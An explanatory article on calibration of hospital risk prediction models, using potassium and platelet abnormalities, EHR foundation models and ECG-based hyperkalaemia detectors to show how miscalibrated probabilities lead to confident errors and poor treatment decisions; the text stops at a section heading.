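# Calibrated uncertainty in hospital prediction models: rare laboratory abnormalities and confident errors

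## What does it mean for a hospital risk prediction to be calibrated?

A clinical prediction model uses a patient's hospital records to estimate the probability of an outcome, such as a 3% chance that the next potassium test will be dangerously high or a 20% chance of readmission within a month. The model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often the outcomes occur. For example, of the patients given a 10% risk, about 10% have the outcome. Doctors need calibrated probabilities because they use them to decide whom to test, treat or watch more closely.

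Researchers often don't check calibration. Systematic reviews cited in *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) found that studies assess it far less often than discrimination, which is how well a model ranks patients from low to high risk. A model can rank patients very well and still give them very inaccurate risk estimates.

### From a record to a probability

The patient record that goes into such a model is a list of events, each with a time, a code from a standard medical dictionary and sometimes a value. *EHRSHOT* (Wornow, Steinberg and colleagues, 2023) released the records of 6,739 Stanford Medicine patients in this form as a public benchmark for prediction models. The records include diagnoses, procedures, prescriptions, laboratory results and basic facts such as age, but not doctors' notes or images. The average patient has about 6,200 events.

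The simpler way to turn such a list into a prediction is to count how often each code occurs in it. A gradient boosting machine, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, then learns from past patients which counts go with the outcome. The newer way uses an EHR foundation model, a large network pretrained on electronic health records and then adapted to many prediction tasks. Wornow, Bedi and colleagues (2024), in *Context Clues*, describe the steps. Each event becomes a token, the unit that the network reads, and a laboratory value becomes one of ten tokens according to which tenth of past values it falls in. The network has already learned to predict the next event in the timelines of some 2.5 million patients. It reads the new patient's tokens in order and condenses the history into a list of numbers, x₁, x₂ and so on. A logistic regression, fitted to past patients whose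 results are known, turns that list into a probability p̂:

p̂ = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

Fitting the model determines the weights w. z is the log-odds of the prediction, the logarithm of p̂ / (1 − p̂), which is 0 for a risk of 50% and about −3.5 for a risk of 3%. The standard measures of calibration use this scale.

The meaning of a predicted probability depends on when the model runs. In EHRSHOT, the model predicts a single laboratory result immediately before it arrives. In *A Multi-Center Study on the Adaptability of a Shared Foundation Model*, Guo, Fries and colleagues (2023) applied the Stanford model to data from The Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto (SickKids) and to MIMIC, a public dataset from a Boston hospital. They made each prediction at midnight on the day of admission, counted any abnormal result from then until discharge, and excluded patients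 whose result had already been abnormal before midnight. A 3% risk of high potassium in EHRSHOT means that 3 in 100 such tests come back high. In the Toronto and Boston set-up, it means that 3 in 100 such patients have a high result at some point in the rest of their stay.

### Potassium, platelets and how rare they are

Hyperkalaemia is too much potassium in the blood, often because the kidneys fail to clear it. According to *Machine learning models for early prediction of potassium lowering effectiveness*, it disturbs the electrical activity of heart muscle and can cause fatal rhythms. Thrombocytopenia is a shortage of platelets, the cell fragments that start a blood clot. According to *The evolving landscape of platelet therapy*, most people have no symptoms while their count stays above 50 × 10⁹ per litre. Below 30 they may bleed from minor injuries, and below 10 they may bleed with no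 visible cause.

EHRSHOT grades hyperkalaemia as mild above 5.5 mmol/L, moderate above 6 and severe above 7. It grades thrombocytopenia as mild below 150 × 10⁹/L, moderate below 100 and severe below 50. The platelet bands match those in clinical papers such as *Incidence, Risk Factors, and Outcomes of Thrombocytopenia in Older Medical Inpatients*. The potassium bands are less settled: *The burden of hyperkalaemia in chronic kidney disease* starts severe hyperkalaemia at 6.5, whereas the paper on potassium lowering starts it above 7.5. A potassium of 6.8 is severe on one scale and moderate on the other two, so two models that both predict "severe hyperkalaemia" may be predicting different events.

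The cut-off also determines whether the outcome is rare. Hypoglycaemia, or low blood glucose, belongs in the comparison because both projects include it.

| Outcome | Where | Cases | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potassium above 5.5 | EHRSHOT test set | 1,554 of 63,653 results | 2.4% |
| Platelets below 150 | EHRSHOT test set | 19,137 of 56,338 results | 34% |
| Glucose below 3.9 | EHRSHOT test set | 1,368 of 100,568 results | 1.4% |
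| Potassium above 7 | SickKids | 352 of 37,960 admissions | 0.9% |
| Potassium above 7 | MIMIC | 375 of 44,055 admissions | 0.9% |
| Platelets below 50 | SickKids | 726 of 37,960 admissions | 1.9% |
| Platelets below 50 | MIMIC | 1,342 of 44,055 admissions | 3.1% |
| Glucose below 3 | SickKids | 459 of 37,960 admissions | 1.2% |
| Glucose below 3 | MIMIC | 719 of 44,055 admissions | 1.6% |

Platelet counts below 150 are common in the Stanford data, so a model that predicts them isn't a rare-event model, but one that predicts counts below 50 could be. Rarity also depends on whether we count results or patients. Only 2.4% of the potassium results in EHRSHOT are high, but 405 of the 1,958 patients tested, about one in five, have at least one high result.

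EHRSHOT's percentages are not those of Stanford's wards, because Wornow and Steinberg's team picked patients partly for having the rarer outcomes, so that every task would have enough cases. The 2023 paper also listed far fewer abnormal results (948 for potassium and 7,960 for platelets) in the same test set than the table does. The table's counts come from the later version of the data that *Context Clues* used.

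### Ranking patients and getting the risk right

Write Y = 1 for a patient who has the outcome and Y = 0 for one who does not. A model is calibrated if, for every value p that it produces,

P(Y = 1 | p̂ = p) = p.

Discrimination is only about how well a model ranks patients by risk. It is usually measured by the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the outcome gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

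Consider ten invented patients who are about to have a potassium test. Three of the results will come back high.

| Patient | Potassium | Risk from Model A | Risk from Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | normal | 80% | 94% |
| 2 | high | 60% | 69% |
| 3 | high | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | normal | 40% | 31% |
| 5 | normal | 25% | 10% |
| 6 | normal | 15% | 3.0% |
| 7 | high | 10% | 1.2% |
| 8 | normal | 8% | 0.8% |
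| 9 | normal | 7% | 0.6% |
| 10 | normal | 5% | 0.3% |

The two models rank the patients in the same order. A patient with high potassium can be paired with a patient with a normal result in 21 ways. The patient with high potassium has the higher predicted risk in 15 of those pairs, so both models have an AUROC of 15/21, or 0.71. Ten patients are far too few to test calibration. But suppose that Model A's predictions match the observed rates in thousands of further patients like these, so that 10% of those given a 10% risk have high potassium, and likewise for its other predictions. Then Model B is badly miscalibrated, because one in ten patients like number 7 has high potassium, while Model B gives them a risk of about one in eighty.

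The AUROC does not detect miscalibration. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme example in which dividing every probability from a cancer model by 100 makes even a woman at very high risk look safe, but leaves the AUROC unchanged. Conversely, a model that gives every SickKids patient a 0.9% risk of severe hyperkalaemia is calibrated, since 0.9% of them have it, but it doesn't help decide which patients to watch.

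Van Calster and McLernon's team describe a real example, a comparison of two British calculators of ten-year cardiovascular risk in 2 million patients. NICE Framingham had an AUROC of 0.776 and QRISK2-2011 had 0.771, so they ranked patients about equally well, but Framingham overestimated risk. At the traditional treatment threshold of 20%, it would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, while the well-calibrated QRISK2 would have selected 110.

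### Intercept and slope

Model B's numbers come from Model A's by a simple rule, which is to double the log-odds. Risks above 50% move towards 100%, and risks below 50% move towards zero. Anyone who knew the rule could undo it by halving Model B's log-odds. In practice nobody knows the rule, but statisticians can estimate it by regressing the outcomes on the predictions:

log-odds of the outcome = a + b × log-odds of the prediction

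The number a is the calibration intercept and b is the calibration slope. A calibrated model has a = 0 and b = 1. Model B has a = 0 and b = 0.5. A slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme, too high for high-risk patients and too low for low-risk patients. A slope above 1 means that they are too close to the average. A positive intercept means that the predicted risks are too low overall, and a negative one means that they are too high. According to the 2024 guidance, analysts usually estimate the intercept in a separate regression that holds the slope at 1, so that it measures only the general level of the predicted risks.

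The ovarian cancer model ADNEX is the worked example in that guidance. In 894 women with an ovarian tumour, it had an AUROC of 0.91 and a slope of 0.93, so it ranked the women well and spread its risks about right. But its intercept was 0.81, and 23% more women had cancer than it predicted. An intercept of 0.81 means the true odds were about 2.2 times the predicted odds, so a predicted risk of 10% corresponded to a true risk of roughly 20%. A model of coronary artery disease did worse in a test on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck. Its intercept was −1.04 and its slope 0.63, so its risks were too high and too extreme.

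A slope as poor as Model B's is realistic when the outcome is rare. In *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction*, Ebrahim (2026) simulated patients whose true risk he knew, which no real dataset allows. With 200 patients and an event rate of 3%, or about six events, a logistic regression designed to cope with few events had a median slope of 0.53 in the simplest scenario.

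### From right on average to right for every kind of patient

The calibration intercept and slope summarize a model's errors in two numbers, and a model can pass both tests while its predicted risks are inaccurate in the middle of the range. Statisticians therefore distinguish four levels of calibration, each stricter than the one before.

Mean calibration requires only that the average predicted risk equal the overall rate. If a model's predictions for 1,000 potassium tests average 2.4%, about 24 of the results should be high. This requirement is easy to meet because errors in opposite directions cancel out. Weak calibration also requires the predictions to have the right spread, so the calibration intercept must be 0 and the slope 1.

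Moderate calibration is the formal definition given above. Among patients with a predicted risk of 10%, 10 in 100 have the outcome, and likewise at every other value. Analysts check it with a calibration curve, which plots the observed share of patients with the outcome against the predicted risk. A calibrated model's curve lies on the diagonal. Summary scores such as the expected calibration error reduce this curve to one number. Van Calster and McLernon's team cite a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the outcome and 200 without for plotting the curve. At a prevalence of 0.9%, finding 200 patients with potassium above 7 takes about 22,000 admissions. Guo and colleagues kept 15% of each site's patients for testing, which at SickKids leaves only about 50 with a potassium that high.

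Strong calibration requires the predicted risk to be right for every combination of patient characteristics. Suppose a model gives 100 patients a 10% risk of high potassium and ten of them have it, but nine of those ten are among the 50 patients with kidney disease. The prediction fits moderate calibration because 10% is right for the group as a whole, but it fails strong calibration because the true risk is 18% for patients with kidney disease and 2% for the others. *Non-parametric inference on calibration of predicted risks* (2023) reports that the statisticians who defined these levels consider strong calibration neither achievable nor strictly desirable. They treat moderate calibration as the goal. Checks between the two levels are still useful. In this example, separate calibration curves for patients with and without kidney disease would expose the error.

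How often a model reaches even the lower levels of calibration depends on how much error is allowed. Ebrahim set limits in advance. For weak calibration, the intercept and slope each had to lie within 0.1 of the ideal, and the average predicted risk had to be within one percentage point of the truth, or 0.3 points when the event rate was 3%. He then trained models on samples of 3,000 patients. At an event rate of 30%, between 75% and 83% of the samples produced a weakly calibrated model, whether he used logistic regression or either of two recent foundation models for tabular data. At 3%, where a sample includes only about 90 events, 35% to 50% did. With a third foundation model, only 1% to 3% did. Because he compared predictions with the true risks, noisy outcomes cannot explain these failures.

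### Confident errors

Miscalibration does the most damage when predicted probabilities are near 0 or 1. A wrong prediction in this range is called a confident error, and its probability gives the reader no reason to check it. Model B gave patient 7 a 1.2% risk of high potassium, but the patient's potassium was high. Patient 1 had a predicted risk of 94% but did not have the abnormality. The first kind of error may leave a patient untreated while the heart is in danger, and the second may lead to treatment for a problem that does not exist.

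A single confident error does not show that a model is miscalibrated. If a calibrated model gives 1,000 patients a 1% risk, about ten of them will have the outcome, and each of those ten predictions will look like a mistake afterwards. The evidence of miscalibration is that such errors happen more often than the predicted risks imply. Among 1,000 patients to whom Model B gives a 1.2% risk of high potassium, about 12 should have it, but about 100 do. Among 1,000 patients given a 94% risk, about 60 should turn out normal, but 200 do.

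When an abnormality is rare, it is hard to notice that a model has wrongly given a patient a low risk. If fewer than 1% of admissions involve a potassium above 7, a sensible model gives nearly everyone a risk close to zero and is nearly always right. The patients it misses have similarly low predicted risks, so they are hard to tell apart from the rest.

### Uncertainty about the patient and about the model

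A predicted risk of 30% means that of 100 similar patients, about 30 will have the outcome, and nobody can tell which 30 (Riley, Collins and colleagues, 2025, *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*). Statisticians call this uncertainty about individual patients aleatoric, and more training data will not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty is doubt about the 30% itself, since another sample of patients or another modelling choice might have produced 15% or 45%.

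The second kind can be large even when a model looks excellent. In *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025) trained 59,400 models of ovarian cancer, varying the method, the measurements and the hospital that supplied the data. With 10,000 training patients each, the models had an average AUROC above 0.9, yet the central 95% of their risk estimates for a single woman spanned 39 percentage points on average. Cancer was common in these data (37% of tumours). The spread would be narrower for a rare outcome, but it could still include the risk at which a doctor would act. Calibration does not show which estimate is a woman's own risk, because each model compares her with a different group of similar patients, and each can be accurate for its group.

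## What can go wrong for a patient when a rare abnormality is mispredicted?

A wrong probability harms a patient only when someone acts on it, for example by skipping a blood test or starting a treatment. Treatments for high potassium and low platelets carry their own risks, so overestimating the probability of either can harm a patient, as can underestimating it. In hospital, a blood test usually corrects the mistake soon afterwards, so the harm depends largely on what staff do before the result comes back.

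### Missing a high potassium

The current UK guideline, *Treatment of Acute Hyperkalaemia in Adults* by Alfonzo, Harrison and colleagues (2026), defines hyperkalaemia as a blood potassium of 5.5 mmol/L or more. It is mild up to 5.9, moderate from 6.0 to 6.4 and severe from 6.5. If a blood test in the community unexpectedly finds hyperkalaemia, the guideline recommends repeating the test within three days for a mild case and within one day for a moderate case. A severe case needs urgent assessment in hospital, because the heart may go into a dangerous rhythm or stop.

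EHRSHOT's severe category for high potassium starts above 7 mmol/L, so a model trained on it learns to classify a patient at 6.8 mmol/L as negative, even though the UK guideline considers that patient an emergency.

If a model gives a patient with rising potassium a risk near zero, a doctor may put off the blood test or watch the patient less closely while the level keeps climbing. An electrocardiogram (ECG) does not reliably reveal the error, because the typical changes can be absent even when potassium is dangerously high, according to the review *Deep Learning Applied to 12-Lead ECGs*.

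Alfonzo and colleagues cite a study in which 18.1% of patients with hyperkalaemia (high blood potassium) died in hospital, compared with 3.9% of those with normal potassium. Other studies they cite report death rates above 30% for patients with potassium above 6.5 mmol/L. But these figures overstate the harm from a missed prediction, because patients with high potassium often have failing kidneys and other serious illnesses that would have put them at risk anyway.

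### A false alarm for high potassium

A false alarm can lead to an unnecessary blood test or, worse, to a doctor stopping a drug the patient needs. Inhibitors of the renin–angiotensin system protect people with heart failure or kidney disease, but they also raise potassium, so doctors often reduce or stop them when potassium is high. *Hyperkalaemia in CKD and diabetes* (Bhandari, 2025) reports that patients who stopped these drugs had more protein in their urine, a marker of poor outcomes. The UK guideline favours keeping patients on the inhibitors by adding sodium zirconium cyclosilicate, which binds potassium in the gut. In July 2026, the guideline lowered the potassium level for starting this binder from 6.0 to 5.5 mmol/L in patients with advanced kidney disease or heart failure. It requires a confirmed and persistent high result, so a predicted risk alone would not qualify.

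The greatest danger is insulin, which moves potassium from the blood into the cells but can also lower blood sugar too far, so doctors give it with glucose. *European Resuscitation Council Guidelines 2025 Special Circumstances in Resuscitation* (Lott, Karageorgos and colleagues, 2025) recommends 10 units of insulin with 25 g of glucose for moderate and severe hyperkalaemia (potassium of 6.0 mmol/L or higher). It also recommends a five-hour glucose drip for patients whose blood glucose starts below 7 mmol/L, and calcium to protect the heart for patients with severe hyperkalaemia and ECG changes.

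Even with the glucose, many patients become hypoglycaemic. Chothia, Humphrey and colleagues (2022), in *Hypoglycaemia due to insulin therapy for the management of hyperkalaemia*, pooled studies covering 15,363 patients. Hypoglycaemia, usually defined as a glucose of 3.9 mmol/L or less, followed 17.2% of treatments. Severe hypoglycaemia, at or below 2.2 or 2.8 depending on the study, followed 5.4%. Single hospitals vary a good deal around that average:

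- Coca, Valencia and colleagues (2017), in *Hypoglycemia following intravenous insulin plus glucose for hyperkalemia*, found hypoglycaemia after about 6% of treatments at a hospital that gave 50 g of glucose instead of 25 g.
- Crnobrnja, Metlapalli and colleagues (2020), in *The Association of Insulin-dextrose Treatment with Hypoglycemia in Patients with Hyperkalemia*, found it in 21% of 421 patients. The odds were about two and a half times as high in those with poor kidney function.
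- An audit, *Reducing the harm associated in treating hyperkalaemia with insulin and dextrose*, found it after 34% of treatments in 2019. By 2021 the hospital was using the potassium binder for most patients, and the rate was 4%.

Some hospitals now use less insulin to treat high potassium. According to the 2025 review *Management of hyperkalemia*, the international kidney guideline group KDIGO recommends 5 units, which lowers potassium about as well as a larger dose.

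All the patients in these studies had high potassium, so they benefited from the insulin, whereas a patient treated because of a false alarm would face the risk without that benefit. The studies don't directly measure the risk for such a patient, because many of their patients had kidney failure, which slows the clearance of insulin. If the pooled rates applied, 100 needless treatments would cause about 17 cases of hypoglycaemia, five of them severe.

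Hypoglycaemia is more dangerous because it comes late, a median of 124 minutes after the insulin in the pooled studies. By then the laboratory has usually reported a normal potassium, and the staff may think the episode is over. In *Predicting hypoglycemia after treatment of hyperkalemia with insulin and glucose (Glu-K60 score)*, a study of 385 treated patients, hypoglycaemia lasted a median of 253 minutes. The UK guideline therefore recommends six hours of glucose monitoring after insulin, and a patient treated by mistake needs this monitoring as much as any other.

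### Low platelets

Doctors transfuse platelets at counts much lower than the 150 × 10⁹/L that defines thrombocytopenia. The current international guideline, *Platelet Transfusion* (Metcalf, Nahirniak and colleagues, 2025), is based on 21 randomised trials and 13 observational studies. Its main thresholds for adults are listed below.

| Situation | When to transfuse platelets (count × 10⁹/L) |
|---|---|
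| Chemotherapy, no bleeding | below 10 |
| Central line in a place where staff can press on the vein | below 10 |
| Lumbar puncture | below 20 |
| Major surgery away from the brain and spine | below 50 |
| Bleeding in the brain, no operation | not above 100 |
| Heart surgery without major bleeding | not routinely |

A correct prediction that a count will fall below 150 would therefore change little for most patients. A prediction of a count below 50 matters more because surgery becomes riskier below that level. Many clinicians also use 50 as the lowest count at which they give full doses of anticoagulants, drugs that prevent and treat blood clots. According to lecture slides published by ARUP, a Utah laboratory, the 2025 guideline does not cover patients with thrombocytopenia who are taking anticoagulants.

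If a model wrongly predicts that a patient has a low risk of a low platelet count and nobody checks the count, a doctor may do a lumbar puncture when the count is 15, and bleeding around the spinal cord can press on the nerves. The patient may also start or continue a full dose of an anticoagulant when the count is low enough for a minor bleed to become a major one.

A false alarm for a low platelet count can lead to an unnecessary transfusion. Transfused platelets can overload the circulation or injure the lungs, as Smith notes in a summary of the guideline for clinicians. AABB (2025), the blood-transfusion association that helped write the guideline, adds that restrictive use eases shortages and reduces costs. A false alarm can also lead a doctor to withhold an anticoagulant from a patient with a clot in the leg or lung, allowing the clot to grow. This second harm is probably more likely,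 because staff can easily check the count before ordering platelets, but a doctor worried about bleeding may delay an anticoagulant dose while waiting for the result.

### Why not just do the blood test?

A misprediction usually matters little when blood is already on its way to the laboratory, because the measured potassium level or platelet count will replace the prediction within about an hour. EHRSHOT's laboratory prediction tasks are of this kind. They are a fair way to compare models, but the predictions would be of almost no use to a doctor.

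Even when a faster answer would help, a rapid blood test may provide it more accurately than a model. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Electrocardiography for Potassium Abnormality Detection and Estimation* (Kaur, Gill and colleagues, 2026) reviews 33 studies of models that estimate potassium from an ECG. In one critical-care study, the ECG model and a bedside blood-gas machine both gave results about 35 minutes before the central laboratory, but the blood-gas machine was more accurate, with an AUROC of 0.933 against 0.884.

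The objection fails in other cases, such as emergencies in which doctors can't wait for the laboratory. BMJ Best Practice's *Hyperkalaemia in adults* advises starting treatment before the blood result if the ECG shows signs of hyperkalaemia. A high predicted risk could persuade doctors to treat more patients this early, which would help if the prediction were right but expose them to insulin unnecessarily if it were wrong. Staff could use the extra half hour more safely by preparing the treatment when an ECG model raises an alert and giving it only once the laboratory confirms the high potassium.

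A randomised trial tested such alerts in a Taiwanese emergency department. It enrolled 14,989 patients, according to Veeva's registry page for the trial, *Artificial Intelligence identified Dyskalemia using Electrocardiogram (AIDE)*. Kaur and colleagues report that similar shares of patients in the two arms received treatment for high potassium, at 8.0% and 7.7%. Among patients whom the model correctly flagged, 69.1% received treatment within three hours, compared with 41.6% without the alert. The alert missed almost half of the cases. The faster treatment was a subgroup result, and it does not show that the alert reduced arrhythmias or deaths.

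A prediction can also be made before anyone has considered a blood test. The midnight predictions for the Toronto and Boston hospitals cover the rest of the stay, so a doctor could order an earlier test, review a patient's drugs or postpone a procedure. This is probably the main use for platelet predictions, since platelets have no quick bedside test comparable to an ECG.

Outside hospital, a patient may go months without a test. The UK guideline recommends testing people at risk because of kidney disease, heart failure or diabetes two to four times a year. A home device could check for high potassium between tests.

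Finally, a hospital might use predictions to decide which tests to skip, since most potassium results are normal. This removes the safeguard the sceptic relies on. When every patient has a blood test, staff can see from the results which predictions were falsely reassuring. If the model wrongly gives a patient a low risk and the hospital skips the test, staff may learn of the mistake only when the patient becomes ill. The hospital also loses the data it would need to find out how often this happens.

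### The Mayo Clinic's ECG model

A neural network can learn signs of high potassium in the ECG that doctors miss. In a study that Kaur and colleagues cite, emergency physicians recognised only about 20% of hyperkalaemia cases from the ECG. The Mayo Clinic model, from 2019, is an 11-layer network that reads two of the ECG's twelve leads. It outputs a number between 0 and 1, which its developers describe as the probability of a potassium level above 5.5.

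Harmon, Heinrich and colleagues (2024), in *Mortality Risk Stratification Utilizing Artificial Intelligence Electrocardiogram for Hyperkalemia*, applied an AI electrocardiogram model for hyperkalemia to 11,234 patients admitted to the Mayo Clinic's cardiac intensive care unit between 2007 and 2018. They defined raised potassium as 5 mmol/L or more and flagged any score above 0.5.

| Score | Potassium | Patients | Median score | Median potassium | Died in hospital |
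|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.5 | raised | 875 | 0.73 | 5.4 | 19.0% |
| Above 0.5 | not raised | 2,935 | 0.64 | 4.3 | 10.5% |
| 0.5 or below | raised | 576 | 0.34 | 5.2 | 15.1% |
| 0.5 or below | not raised | 6,848 | 0.29 | 4.1 | 6.7% |

The miscalibration is visible even in the overall figures. The model flagged 3,810 patients, but only 1,451 in the whole unit had a raised potassium. Every flagged patient had a score above 0.5, so more than half of them would have had the condition if the scores were calibrated. Only 23% did. The average score over all patients was 0.39, about three times the observed rate of 12.9%. The model had also learned to predict potassium above 5.5, which is rarer than raised potassium as the study defined it, so the true gap is larger.

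Harmon's team calls its analysis exploratory and did not aim to validate the model's probabilities. The team could not confirm exactly when each ECG and blood sample was taken. Treatment between the two might have lowered some patients' potassium, so a few of the apparent false alarms may have been correct when the ECG was recorded. This can't explain much of the gap. For half of the flags to be right, potassium would have had to return to normal in more than 1,000 patients between measurements that the team assumes were usually an hour or two apart.

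The study's main question was whether the score predicts death, and it does to some extent. Patients with false alarms died in hospital more often than patients with a low score and no raised potassium (10.5% against 6.7%). They were also older and had more kidney disease and heart failure. After adjustment for age, other illnesses and severity, their odds of death were still 1.21 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.02 to 1.44). The researchers suggest that the network detects undiagnosed heart disease.

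A false alarm from this model may still be a reason to look at the patient again, but not to treat them for high potassium. The median potassium in the false-alarm group was 4.3 mmol/L, and insulin lowers a high potassium by about 1 mmol/L within an hour. If it lowered these patients' potassium as much, many would fall below 3.5, the usual limit for low potassium, which can also disturb the heart's rhythm.

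ECG estimates may also mislead staff about whether a treatment has worked. *Monitoring serum potassium concentration in patients with severe hyperkalemia* used another ECG model to follow 76 patients through treatment. The average laboratory potassium value fell from 7.3 to 4.1, while the average ECG estimate fell only from 6.6 to 5.0. The model's estimates were too low before treatment, which understated the danger, and too high afterwards, which made patients look less fully treated than they were.

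### Pocket-K and the negative predictive value

Pocket-K is a newer model for use outside hospital. It needs only lead I, the one that smartwatches and handheld recorders usually capture. Tang, Zhao and colleagues describe it in *Artificial intelligence-enabled single-lead ECG for non-invasive hyperkalemia detection* (2026). They started from ECGFounder, a network pretrained on more than ten million ECGs, and trained it further on ECGs from a Beijing hospital, each matched to a potassium measurement taken within an hour of the recording.

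The model's AUROC for potassium above 5.5 was 0.936 in held-out patients from the same Beijing data, 0.858 in later patients at that hospital, and 0.808 at a hospital in Tianjin with different ECG equipment. Performance often drops like this between hospitals. Tang and colleagues emphasise that the negative predictive value in Tianjin was above 99.3%, meaning that more than 99.3% of patients without a flag did not have high potassium. They present this as support for using the model to rule out the condition.

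When a condition is rare, almost any model has a high negative predictive value. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 ECGs come from people with high potassium. A model that never raises a flag has a negative predictive value of 99.0%. A poor model that misses half of the cases and flags a fifth of the normal ECGs would still pass the 99.3% mark. It leaves 7,920 normal ECGs and 50 with high potassium unflagged, so its negative predictive value is 7,920 / 7,970, or 99.4%.

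The Tianjin results for potassium of 6.0 or more show the same thing with real data. Tang and colleagues report that the model detected 81.52% of these cases, which, along with the confidence interval, is consistent with 75 of 92 cases among 25,223 ECGs. The model's negative predictive value was 99.91%, compared with 99.64% for calling every ECG normal. This is a real improvement, lowering the risk among people without a flag from about 0.36% to 0.09%. But the model still missed 17 of the 92 cases, nearly one in five, which a reader could not tell from the negative predictive value alone.

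Tang and colleagues report only that the positive predictive value declined where the condition was less common, but their other numbers allow an estimate for potassium of 6.0 or more. If 17 missed cases correspond to a negative predictive value of 99.91%, the model cleared roughly 19,500 ECGs and flagged about 5,700. Only 75 of the flags were right, or about 1.3%. This is close to the lowest value Kaur and colleagues report for other ECG models, which is 1.4% in an unselected population. The values they report are higher in emergency departments (3%), in intensive care (13%) and among patients with advanced kidney disease (about 15% and 29%), so these models make more sense for people who are already at high risk.

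Tang and colleagues report no calibration results, which they leave to future studies, but their prototype still gives its user a percentage. In their demonstration it showed 74.5% for a patient with a potassium of 6.9 and 0.1% for one with a potassium of 4.1. Two correct examples can't show whether about three in four people who see 74.5% on their phone have high potassium. In hospital a blood test would soon reveal a wrong prediction, but someone at home who sees 0.1% has little reason to get one. Peking University First Hospital is now recruiting for a randomised trial of an ECG device for monitoring hyperkalaemia, according to DecenTrialz's *Monitoring Hyperkalemia Using Point-of-care AI-enabled ECG Device*.

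## How does a wrong probability become a wrong decision?

A wrong probability leads to a wrong decision when it puts a patient on the wrong side of the threshold probability, the predicted risk at which a clinician would act. Suppose a doctor orders an urgent potassium test for anyone with a risk of 10% or more. If a model predicts 30% for a patient whose true risk is 50%, it is off by 20 percentage points, but the doctor orders the test either way. If it predicts 12% for a patient whose true risk is 3%, it is off by only 9 points, but the doctor orders a needless test. The harm from miscalibration therefore depends on where the threshold lies.

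### Where the threshold comes from

Acting helps a patient who has the outcome. Call that benefit B. It harms a patient who doesn't have it, through side effects, cost or delay. Call that harm H. For a patient with risk p, acting gains pB on average and loses (1 − p)H. The gain is larger when

p > H / (H + B)

The right-hand side is the threshold probability, t. If a doctor thinks missing one case is nine times as bad as one needless test, then H = 1, B = 9 and t = 10%. The same equation gives t / (1 − t) = H / B, so choosing a threshold also means choosing how to weigh needless tests against missed cases. A doctor who uses a threshold of 10% accepts up to nine needless tests for each case found, and one who uses 1% accepts up to 99.

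Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019), in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, calculate a threshold for operating on women with an ovarian tumour. They assume that 95% of women with an undetected cancer die or become severely ill, against 15% of those whose cancer is found in time, a difference of 80 percentage points. They also assume that surgery on a benign tumour causes serious complications in 5% of women. The threshold for surgery is then a cancer probability of 5 / (5 + 80), or about 6%.

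A more effective treatment lowers the risk threshold for treating. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, imagine a drug that prevents heart attacks but causes an equally bad side effect in 1% of the people who take it. If the drug prevents a tenth of heart attacks, its benefit equals its harm for patients with a 10% risk of heart attack. If it prevents a fifth, the break-even risk is 5%.

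None of these inputs comes from the training data. Developers often choose a cut-off from the data anyway, or use 50%, which treats missed cases and false alarms as equally bad. With a rare outcome, a 50% cut-off can make a sound model look useless. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues, 2022) simulated an outcome with a prevalence of 1%. At a 50% cut-off, models trained on the unaltered data typically caught none of the cases, because almost no patient had a risk that high. Lowering the cut-off to the prevalence gave a much better balance between cases caught and false alarms.

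### Net benefit

The exchange rate also lets us score a model's decisions. Count the true positives (TP) and false positives (FP) among n patients, and charge each false positive at the rate that the threshold implies:

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t / (1 − t)

Net benefit is measured in true positives per patient, so a net benefit of 0.01 is equivalent to finding one case in every 100 patients with no needless tests. Testing no one has a net benefit of 0. Testing everyone has a positive net benefit when the threshold is below the prevalence and a negative one when it is above. A model has to beat both policies to be worth using, since a hospital can follow either without a model.

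### Ten thousand invented patients

In this example, 10,000 hospital patients have already had one potassium result, and staff can either order an urgent repeat for a patient or wait for the next routine sample. The example assumes that staff order the repeat when the predicted probability of high potassium reaches 10%. High potassium would turn out to be present in 240 of the patients, matching the 2.4% prevalence in the EHRSHOT results.

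A calibrated model sorts them into the six groups below. An inflated model ranks them in the same order but overstates the odds forty-fold, while a deflated model understates the odds forty-fold.

| True risk (calibrated model) | Patients | With high potassium | Inflated model | Deflated model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 200 | 100 | 97.6% | 2.4% |
| 20% | 300 | 60 | 90.9% | 0.6% |
| 5% | 500 | 25 | 67.8% | 0.13% |
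| 2% | 2,000 | 40 | 44.9% | 0.05% |
| 0.5% | 2,000 | 10 | 16.7% | 0.01% |
| 0.1% | 5,000 | 5 | 3.8% | 0.003% |

All three models rank patients in the same order, so they have the same AUROC, 0.92. A forty-fold error in the odds is realistic, because training on equal numbers of cases and non-cases inflates them by about that much when the real prevalence is 2.4%.

When the inflated model predicts a 10% risk, its odds are 1 to 9, but the true odds are 1 to 360, a risk of about 0.28%. The model therefore flags every patient whose true risk is above 0.28%, which is half of this population.

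| Policy at a 10% threshold | Flagged | Cases found | Cases missed | PPV | Net benefit per 10,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated model | 500 | 160 | 80 | 32% | +122 |
| Inflated model | 5,000 | 235 | 5 | 4.7% | −294 |
| Deflated model | 0 | 0 | 240 | none flagged | 0 |
| Test everyone | 10,000 | 240 | 0 | 2.4% | −844 |
| Test no one | 0 | 0 | 240 | none flagged | 0 |

For the calibrated model, the sum is 160 − 340/9 = 122. For the inflated model, it is 235 − 4,765/9 = −294, which is worse than ordering no urgent repeats.

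The inflated model finds 75 more cases but leads to 4,425 more needless tests, or 59 for each extra case. A cautious doctor might accept this, which implies a threshold of about 1.7%. That doctor would do better to apply the 1.7% threshold to the calibrated model, which would then flag 3,000 patients and find 225 cases.

### When the risks are too low

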